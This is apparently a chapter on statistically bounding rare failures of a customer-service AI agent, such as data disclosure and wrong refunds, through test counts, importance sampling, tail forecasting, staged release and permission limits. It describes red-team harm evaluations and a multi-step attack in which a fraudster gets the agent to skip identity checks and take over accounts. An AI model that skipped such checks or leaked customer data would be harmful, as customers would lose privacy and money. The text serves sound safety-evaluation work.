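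#### Plans that allow a failure or two

A rule that requires zero failures also rejects many good agents. An agent that fails in 0.2% of runs has a fifth of the failure rate allowed by a 1% limit, but it completes 300 runs without a failure only 55% of the time. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, uses a stricter rule. Its audits had to show with 99% confidence that an event occurred in fewer than 5% of episodes, and they allowed no occurrences in 96 episodes. If the true rate is 1%, well inside the limit, this condition is met only 38% of the time.

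A team that allows one or two failures in a larger sample keeps the same protection against accepting a bad agent and accepts more good ones. To allow zero, one or two failures, the team needs enough runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, two or three failures, respectively, when the failure rate is 1%.

| Runs | Failures allowed | Agent at 1% passes | Agent at 0.2% passes | Agent at 0.1% passes |
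|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 55% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 5% | 76% | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 5% | 87% | 97% |

The company has to choose the row before the test. If it plans for 299 clean runs, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 473 runs with one failure allowed, an agent with a 1% failure rate passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The company may reasonably decide to stop and investigate after even one data disclosure, whatever the plan allows, but the statistics do not require it.

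### How far clean testing can go

Software engineers encountered the limits of failure-free testing in the early 1990s, when aircraft makers began to rely on software for flight control. In 1992, Miller and co-authors published Bayesian formulas for estimating the failure probability of a program that has passed every random test. Testers can use the formulas to include prior assumptions and to adjust the estimate if the mix of inputs changes. With a uniform prior and no failures in n tests, the estimate is 1/(n + 2), which is the 0.25% average in the table of priors.

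Littlewood and Strigini asked in 1993 what testing could show about systems that must fail less than once in a billion hours. Their best-known result is that, without other evidence, software that has worked for t hours has about an even chance of working for another t, which is the one-half result above in hours instead of runs. At the required rate, a 95% bound would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli also concluded in 1993 that testing cannot feasibly demonstrate such low rates, and that two proposed alternatives do not solve the problem. Models that extrapolate from the rate at which developers remove faults still require too much testing. Running several independently written versions of a program helps only if the versions fail independently, and no feasible experiment can confirm that at such low rates.

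Kaur applies this reasoning to red-team evaluations, in which testers send a model prompts designed to provoke harmful output. The analysis compares two specific hypotheses, a harm rate and half that rate, because developers often claim to have halved a rate. The likelihood ratio is the chance of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its chance under the second. For a clean test it is:

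likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used test, has 520 prompts. A run with no failures is 0.77 times as likely if the true failure rate is 0.1% as it is if the rate is 0.05%. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would therefore lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%. The result still gives a useful 95% upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, but that bound is too high to distinguish the two rates.

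The same test works much better for more common failures. When the two rates being compared are 1% and 0.5%, 458 clean prompts shift the odds tenfold. Kaur also calculates how many clean prompts a decision-maker needs if the two hypotheses start out equally likely and releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The decision-maker needs 915 for a rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%.

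A single failure can be stronger or weaker evidence than a clean test, depending on the harm rate. With 520 prompts, the two are equally strong at a rate of about 0.13%. Below that rate, a clean result was likely under both hypotheses, so one failure shifts the odds more. Above it, the clean result is more surprising and is the stronger evidence.

A rate is hard to distinguish from half that rate. If the alternative to a rate of 0.1% were no harm at all, the ratio for AdvBench would be 0.59 instead of 0.77. A team should therefore choose two rates that matter to its own decision. The company might choose 0.05%, which it can tolerate for wrong refunds, and 0.5%, which would make it delay the release. Four hundred clean runs would then give a ratio of 0.16, shifting the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of about six.

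### Failures that take several steps

Some failures happen only when the agent, or someone misusing it, succeeds at several steps in a row. To take over a customer's account, for example, a fraudster might have to get the agent to skip an identity check, open the record, change the email address and reset the password. Runs in which every step succeeds are rare, so evaluators test each step separately, starting from a prepared point in the sequence.

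Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculate what such a test shows when every step fails every time. Their example has four steps, each tested ten times with no success. They want the chance of completing the chain to be at most 1%, with 97.5% confidence. The answer depends on what happens after a failed attempt:

- If a failure sends the agent back to the first step, the record covers 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof.
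- If the agent keeps the steps it has completed, the same record covers only 10 attempts.

If each step succeeds with a small probability p, the chance of completing four steps within B attempts is about B × p⁴ when a failure erases all progress. When progress survives a failure, the chance is about (B × p)⁴/24, which rises with the fourth power of B. The forty failures allow the largest product of the four step probabilities when all four are equal, at about 8.8% each. With full resets, 0.088⁴ is about 1 in 16,600, so the chance of completing all four steps approaches 1% after about 170 attempts.

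In published tests, two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten unguided runs at each step of a task that involved implementing a research paper. The testers reported a chance below 1 in 2,700 that a single complete trial would succeed. The new calculation shows how much less a team can conclude from the same results when the agent can keep trying.

Both figures for repeated attempts assume that the success rate at each step in deployment, whatever has happened before, does not exceed the rate from the prepared starting point. The test does not check this assumption, and a single hidden cause can make it false. For example, if a certain phrasing makes the agent drop all its checks, a fraudster who gets past one step will get past the rest, so the chance of completing two steps is p instead of p². Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cite earlier work in which step-by-step estimates understated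 the success rate of complete attempts. A company that tests its account protections separately should therefore also test some complete attempts, and it should make the agent discard partial progress after a failed check.

### Zeros reported without a usable count

Readers cannot calculate any of these bounds from a report that gives zero failures but not the number of runs. For *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) looked for one zero or near-zero safety result from each of eight AI developers, in documents from January 2025 to August 2026.

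| Developer | Reported result | Count given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No successful attempt at one research task | 0 of 10 attempts |
| Anthropic | No reverse-engineering challenge solved | 0 of 4 challenges, up to 30 attempts each |
| Google DeepMind | No hacking challenge of this set solved | 0 of 13 challenges, 5 to 30 attempts each |
| Amazon, xAI, Meta, Microsoft | Various statements of low risk | No denominator in the selected claim |
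| Mistral | No qualifying document found | None |

The three counts have different units. OpenAI's ten attempts put an upper bound of about 26% on the success rate for that task. Anthropic's result could count as 4 challenges or as roughly 120 attempts, but neither the challenges nor the attempts are independent draws from all such challenges. For any one challenge, 30 failed attempts put an upper bound of about 10% on the success rate per attempt.

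Singh warns that the audit does not measure how common the practice is, because it took one claim per developer and the same developers may give denominators elsewhere. But Kaur's separate review of nine public disclosures found only one result that gave both an exact number of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials.

A result in Anthropic's report on Claude 2 shows why the unit matters. The model gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. The report omits how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is what users experience. Dividing 4 by 1,640 would be wrong because 4 is a count of prompts and 1,640 is a count of responses. The equivalent error in an agent pilot is to divide the number of tasks with a failure by the number of runs.

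### What the team may sign

A report of zero failures should include five facts: the number of independent runs, where the requests came from, which version of the agent handled them, how well the grader recognises the failure, and the failure rate the team would accept. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, is a good model. Its test for false alarms found none among 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. The researchers called this a pass because they had set a tolerance of 20% in advance. They also stated that the result does not mean the evaluator never raises false alarms, and that it does not extend to new kinds of component.

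The company may sign this:

"Graders found no disclosure of another customer's data in 400 independent runs of the release version on randomly chosen customer requests from last month. If the graders recognise at least 90% of disclosures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the disclosure rate is 0.83%, or about 415 in 50,000 such runs."

If the company also states its tolerance, a reader can see whether the bound is low enough. If it tolerated only one disclosure a year, the bound would be thousands of times too high for the pilot to support a release.

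It may not sign any of these:

- "The agent does not disclose customer data." An agent that does so in 1 of every 200 runs would pass a clean pilot of 400 about 13% of the time.
- "We expect about 370 disclosures a month." The figure is the most that the data allow at 95% confidence. With the uniform prior the average is about 125, and with the Jeffreys prior about 60.
- "Failures that did not appear in the pilot affect at most 0.75% of runs." The upper bound on the missing mass is three times as high and allows about 1,150 such runs a month.

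## Learning about failures too rare for random sampling

The company would need to judge about 30,000 independent runs and find no data disclosures to bring the 95% upper bound on the disclosure rate down to 0.01%. A rate at that bound would still mean an average of five disclosures a month at 50,000 runs a month.

*Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) reports that one coding agent cost $225 to run on a test of 500 tasks. At that price per task, 30,000 runs would cost $13,500. Having a person judge the runs could cost more, since at four minutes per conversation it would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

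A team can reduce the number of runs it needs by concentrating them on requests that are likely to fail, or it can spread the runs over a gradual release. If neither is enough, it can limit the damage a failure does.

### Oversampling risky requests

Stratified sampling uses the same weighted formula that corrected for the volunteers who avoided payment disputes, but here the team deliberately gives risky classes a much larger share of test runs than they have in production.

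Suppose the company thinks disclosures are most likely when a customer asks about an order from someone else's account, and 2% of production runs include such a request. A random pilot of 400 runs would include about eight. The company instead tests 1,000 of these requests and 1,000 ordinary ones.

| Request class | Share of production | Runs | Disclosures | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
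| Someone else's order | 2% | 1,000 | 5 | 0.02 × 0.5% = 0.01% |
| Ordinary requests | 98% | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |

The estimate is 0.01%, or five disclosures a month. A random sample would need about 50,000 runs to show five disclosures.

The upper bound is much less favourable, because after 1,000 clean ordinary runs the disclosure rate in that class could still be 0.3%, or about 147 disclosures a month. Oversampling reduces the number of runs needed to measure a failure where the team expects it, but not the number needed to rule it out elsewhere. To get the ordinary class's contribution down to 0.01%, the company would still need about 29,400 clean ordinary runs, unless it had other evidence about that class. For example, if the software blocked access to other customers' records in ordinary conversations, only the risky class would matter. A thousand clean runs of the risky class would then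 limit the overall rate to 0.006%, the same bound as 50,000 clean random runs.

The estimate also depends on the 2%. If the true share were 4%, the disclosure rate would be twice as high.

#### Importance sampling

Importance sampling applies the same idea to individual requests. The team draws requests from a test distribution Q instead of the production distribution P, and corrects each failure by the ratio of the two:

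estimate = (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is 1 if the run on request xᵢ failed and 0 if it did not. On average, request x contributes Q(x) × f(x) × P(x)/Q(x). The two Qs cancel and leave f(x) × P(x), which, summed over all requests, gives the production failure rate. This works only if Q(x) is above zero for every request that can fail.

In the company's example, half of the test runs are risky requests, so each risky request has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and each ordinary request has a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. The five disclosures give an estimate of 5 × 0.04/2,000, or 0.01%, as before. One disclosure among the ordinary requests would have added 1.96/2,000 and raised the estimate to 0.108%, nearly eleven times as high.

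The estimate can be badly wrong if the test rarely samples some of the requests that cause failures. Suppose ordinary requests do cause disclosures, at a rate of 0.1%, so the true overall rate is 0.108%. If the company used only 20 of the 2,000 runs on ordinary requests, it would have a 98% chance of seeing no disclosures from them. Its estimate would then be about 0.01%, with no sign in the data that this was too low. In the other 2% of tests, one ordinary disclosure with a weight of 98 would push the estimate to about 4.9%. The estimates would average out to the true rate over many tests, but almost every one would be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

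### When failures cluster in a few inputs

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (five nines means a 99.999% success rate), Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find the risky inputs automatically. They varied the names and numbers in nine templates for school mathematics problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. Three small language models answered each problem several times, and a failure was counted when the most common answer was wrong.

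The failures clustered heavily around particular parameter values. In three combinations of template and model that the researchers highlight, a single value of one parameter accounted for 81% to 86% of the failures. One model failed a problem about sugar and water mainly when the ratio included exactly one cup of water, because it converted the cup into 16 teaspoons.

Their method has four steps:

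1. Draw problem versions at random and record which ones fail.
2. Raise the probability of the names and numbers that occur often in the failures, and draw again. Repeat this for ten rounds.
3. Mix the original distribution back in, at 10% to 50%. This keeps every version possible and limits the weight of any single failure to between 2 and 10.
4. Draw a final sample and weight the failures back.

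The savings over random sampling with an equally narrow confidence interval ranged from none to a factor of 156. The largest saving was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, with a majority vote over 16 answers. With four answers, the saving on that template almost disappeared. Voting removes random slips and leaves the failures that a particular input causes every time, which the method can target. A customer gets one run of an agent, not a majority vote, so a pilot team should expect savings closer to the low end.

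The method also needs some observed failures to learn where they occur. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of template and model with too few failures to study. When a million runs produced no failures, they reported the usual upper bound on the failure rate for such a sample, 0.00053% at 99% confidence.

A company could build similar templates for refunds by varying the currency, the age of the order and the number of accounts, and take the production probabilities from its order database. The results would apply only to requests that fit the templates.

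#### Working towards a rare failure in steps

If a failure has degrees of severity, a team can estimate the probability of its rare, severe forms in steps. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) did this for abnormally long and repetitive answers, which waste computing power. The method draws prompts, keeps those that produce the longest answers, generates variations whose answers are at least as long, and repeats. If each step keeps the top tenth, the group left after three steps represents the top 1 in 1,000. If 20% of that group then exceeds the target length, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. The paper estimated such probabilities with as few as 200 evaluations.

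Ordinary red teaming also finds severe failures, but it doesn't show how often they occur, because testers choose prompts that succeed in causing them. Eshra and colleagues can still estimate this probability because they define a prompt distribution in advance, which they build from another model's vocabulary. They warn that the results are reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment. The approach also needs a graded score, such as the size of a wrong refund. A disclosure that either happens or doesn't has no intermediate scores to guide the search.

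### Repeating the same request

Another approach is to run each request many times and measure how often it fails. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests that the models should refuse. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. An automatic judge classified the answers, so some of the increase may be false alarms. A judge that wrongly flagged one sound answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests at least once, even if the model never failed.

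#### Forecasting the worst request

In February 2025, Jones and colleagues published a way to extrapolate from such measurements. The step-by-step procedure is:

1. Estimate the failure probability p of each request in a test set.
2. Take the ten requests with the highest p and convert each to a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. Plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare such a request is, and fit a straight line.
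4. Extend the line to the rarity that matters in deployment, such as the worst request in 100,000.

The straight line means that each tenfold increase in requests divides −ln p by the same number. Suppose the worst request in 100 fails 0.1% of the time and the worst in 1,000 fails 1% of the time. Then −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a ratio of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives 3.07 for the worst in 10,000, or p = 4.6%. Another division gives 2.05 for the worst in 100,000, so a team that had never seen a request fail more than 1% of the time would expect to meet one that fails about 13% of the time.

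The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst query among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. Across test sets of different sizes, 72% of their forecasts of the worst query were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, because some forecasts missed by far more than a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, which is dangerous because it makes a model look safer than it is. A simpler method, which assumed that the scores followed a bell curve, was too low in 72% of cases.

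The forecast relies on the ten requests with the highest failure probabilities, so one unusual request in the test can change it. It also assumes that deployment requests come from the same distribution as the test. Even small differences in wording matter, since Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewrites could change a request's failure probability by several orders of magnitude.

For an agent, the main obstacle is the number of runs required. Jones and colleagues mostly read the probability of a chosen answer directly from the model, without sampling any answers. A team cannot do that for a complete run with many tool calls. Running 1,000 requests 100 times each would leave it with 100,000 runs to judge, over three times the 30,000 it was trying to avoid. Jones and colleagues suggest sampling further only from requests that could still be among the worst ten, which would lower the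 total.

#### Making the failure more common

Importance sampling can also reduce the number of repeats. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then sampled from the altered model. They weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and they could measure rates of about 1 in 10,000 with 500 answers. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, the search for a suitable altered model may also show concrete ways the original can reach the failure.

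Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use the safety training itself. Fine-tuning, a later round of training, changes the probability that a model gives to each next word. The ALE method compares the model before and after fine-tuning and proceeds in three steps:

- **Amplify.** Reverse the change and push further in the same direction, past the original model, until the failure is common.
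- **Locate.** Try several strengths of this reversal without judging any answers. The distance between the altered and original probabilities indicates where failures are common enough to count but not yet almost certain.
- **Estimate.** Judge about 1,000 answers at the chosen strength. The failures give a rate, and their word probabilities show how quickly that rate changes with strength. A straight line on a logarithmic scale then leads back to the real model.

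In one test, the fine-tuned model had to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. At the chosen strength, 124 of 1,024 answers failed, which was enough to estimate a failure rate that would take a few hundred thousand answers to measure by direct sampling. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rates, which went as low as about 1 in 100,000.

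The four misses are part of a wider problem with amplification. In one coding task, the amplified model never wrote any of the faulty programs that the real model wrote, so two estimates based on reweighting were 60 to 80 times too low. The straight-line estimate was 1.3 times too high in that task, but eight times too low in another. A team can't detect this problem in its own data, because it would need the real model's failures to know which ones the amplified model missed.

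ALE needs the word probabilities of both versions of the model, which companies that rent a model through a provider usually don't have. Reichherzer and colleagues also tested only one 8-billion-parameter model on fixed prompts and short pieces of code, so nobody yet knows how well the line holds in conversations with many steps.

#### Choosing which requests to repeat

A team with no access to the model's internals can still choose carefully which requests to repeat. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 safety-test prompts five times each on Qwen 2.5 7B. Five runs per prompt gave nearly the same overall failure rate as 150 (7.50% versus 7.54%), but 790 of the 4,923 prompts with no failures in the five runs failed at least once in a separate set of 150.

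The researchers then trained a model on the prompts' wording and five-run results to rank the clean prompts by risk. The top 10% of the ranked prompts contained 25.4% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 18.7% for a second model, Gemma 3n E4B. Choosing prompts similar to those that had already failed did almost as well for Qwen. A person agreed with the automatic judge on 80% of 200 answers, so some of the hidden failures may be judging errors.

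Asgari and colleagues found a similar advantage for agents. They had a language model pick the 100 tasks that looked hardest from a set of 500 coding tasks. The agent failed 53.0% of those, compared with 27.4% of a random selection. Selecting tasks this way is good for collecting failures to diagnose, but a team that took 53.0% as the agent's overall failure rate would overestimate it by nearly a factor of two. Most failures also remain outside the selected group, so Broadwater and Broadwater caution that a low risk score does not establish that a prompt is safe.

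### Why targeted counts don't belong in the other formulas

A team must define a failure before it can steer sampling towards it. Targeted methods therefore estimate the rates of failures already defined and seldom reveal new types. For example, a search focused on data disclosures will include few runs on ordinary delivery questions, where an unforeseen failure may occur.

The raw counts from targeted runs are also unsuitable for Good-Turing, Chao1 and the rule of three, because they assume that runs represent production. In the stratified example, five disclosures in 2,000 runs is a rate of 0.25%, 25 times the weighted estimate. If none of the 2,000 runs had produced a disclosure, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 0.15%. The correct bound is about 0.29%, because all disclosures in production might come from ordinary requests, which had only 1,000 runs.

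The error in Good-Turing can be larger. Suppose the company adds 1,000 runs aimed at its known failure types to the original 400, and three of the four singletons occur again. The combined data have one singleton in 1,400 runs, so the estimated missing mass falls from 1.0% to 0.07%, even though the agent is no less likely to show a new failure type. Chao1's estimate of the number of unseen types would fall almost to zero for the same reason. Requests that testers write in response to earlier failures distort the counts in the same way.

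Stratified runs are a partial exception if the team draws at random within each class and grades every failure type. The team can then weight each singleton, meaning a type that appears only once in the whole sample, by its class's production share divided by the number of runs in that class. In the company's example, a singleton among the ordinary requests would add 0.98/1,000, or 0.098%, to the estimated missing mass, while one among the risky requests would add 0.02/1,000, or 0.002%.

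The simplest policy is to keep separate records for targeted and random runs. The company can use the targeted runs to find and fix known failures, and the random runs to estimate what remains.

### Staged release

A staged release continues random sampling after the pilot. The company gives the agent to a small share of customers, judges the runs, and expands only if the failure it fears does not occur. By the rule of three, each tenfold increase in clean runs lowers the upper bound on that failure's rate tenfold.

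| Stage | Runs | Share of one month's traffic | Highest rate still plausible before the stage | Disclosures in the stage at that rate | Upper bound if the stage is clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.6% | Unknown | Unknown | 1% |
| 2 | 3,000 | 6% | 1% | 30 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 30,000 | 60% | 0.1% | 30 | 0.01% |
| Full release | 50,000 a month | 100% | 0.01% | 5 a month | |

Without the stages, an agent with a 1% disclosure rate would cause 500 disclosures in its first month. With them, it would cause at most about 30 in stage 2, and far fewer if the company stopped at the first one. The first disclosure would come after 100 runs on average, and the number of customers harmed would then depend on how quickly graders work. If they were 500 runs behind, about five more disclosures would happen before anyone noticed the first.

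The random runs also update the list of failure types. At the pilot's failure rate of 11.5%, stage 2 would produce about 345 failed runs, and the company could use them to calculate the Good-Turing and Chao1 estimates.

#### The cost of judging

In a staged release, the agent's running costs are part of serving customers, but somebody still has to judge the runs. Judging all 33,300 runs in the three stages would take 2,220 hours at four minutes each. If the company judges only a random tenth of stage 3, its sample size falls from 30,000 to 3,000 and the bound rises from 0.01% to 0.1%.

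Automatic checks take less work when the failure is clearly defined. For example, a program can check whether the customer owns each record the agent opens. If it catches 60% of planted disclosures, 30,000 runs without an alert put an upper bound of about 0.017% on the disclosure rate.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends automatic alerts on unusual sequences of tool calls, regular expert review of sampled runs, and a way for users to report failures. User reports help catch wrong answers and missing refunds, but they are a poor check for data disclosure because the person whose data leaked usually took no part in the conversation. A month without complaints therefore cannot replace judging 30,000 runs.

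#### Keeping the version and permissions fixed

The company can add up clean runs only if they come from the same agent. At 5% of traffic, or 2,500 runs a month, stage 3 would take a year, and during that time teams change their prompts and tools and providers update their models. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends treating safety measurements as changeable for this reason and replaying past incidents after every change. A replay shows whether an old failure has returned, but the company still has to start its count of clean runs again. It would do better to use a larger share of traffic for a shorter time once the earlier stages are clean.

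*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests limiting not only an agent's share of traffic but also which users it serves, which tools it can use, how many calls it can make and how much it can spend. These limits reduce harm, but they also mean that clean runs give evidence only about what the agent was allowed to do. If the agent cannot issue refunds in stage 2, its 3,000 clean runs provide no evidence about wrong refunds, and the count of clean runs for that failure starts when the company turns refunds on.

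Some teams begin with a shadow mode, in which the agent proposes an action and a person decides what to do. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) describes this as the first step towards trusting an agent with more autonomy. The agent's bad replies don't reach customers, but the person's replies may take the conversation in a different direction than the agent's would have. Shadow runs are therefore good evidence about single steps but weaker evidence about complete runs.

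If a stage of a release goes badly, a team can usually restore the previous version within minutes. But this does not recover a mistaken refund or take back a customer's address that was shared with a stranger, so relying on a staged release alone is risky for failures that cannot be undone.

### Limiting the damage instead of measuring the rate

For these failures, and any others that would require more test runs than the company can do, the company can limit what happens when the agent fails. The software around the agent has to enforce these limits, because the agent may not follow an instruction in its prompt.

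**Spending caps** limit the loss whatever the failure rate p is. If the company caps automatic refunds at $500 a day in total, it can lose at most $15,000 in a 30-day month, even if every refund is wrong. But once the agent reaches the cap, genuine refunds must wait for a person.

**Human approval** multiplies the failure rate by the share of bad actions that the approver misses. If an approver catches 90% of attempted disclosures, the pilot's bound of 0.75% falls to 0.075% for disclosures that reach a customer, the same bound that 4,000 clean runs would give without an approver. The company also needs evidence for the 90%. An approver who catches all of 100 planted cases may still miss up to 3% of similar ones, and perhaps more when the agent gives a convincing reason. Approval also adds 167 hours of work a month if 10% of runs need it and each approval takes two minutes.

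Withholding permissions from an agent can remove a failure almost entirely. If the record system returns only the logged-in customer's records, the agent cannot look up anyone else's, however it behaves. Engineers can then check a small piece of ordinary software instead of sampling 1.8 million conversations. They still have to look for other ways the agent could see another customer's information, such as a staff note in the logged-in customer's file.

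The company can make a separate release decision for each task the agent performs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes release criteria that depend on an agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of its domain and the scope of what it can do. The company could let the agent answer delivery questions for everyone and issue refunds under a cap, but keep its access to other customers' accounts switched off.
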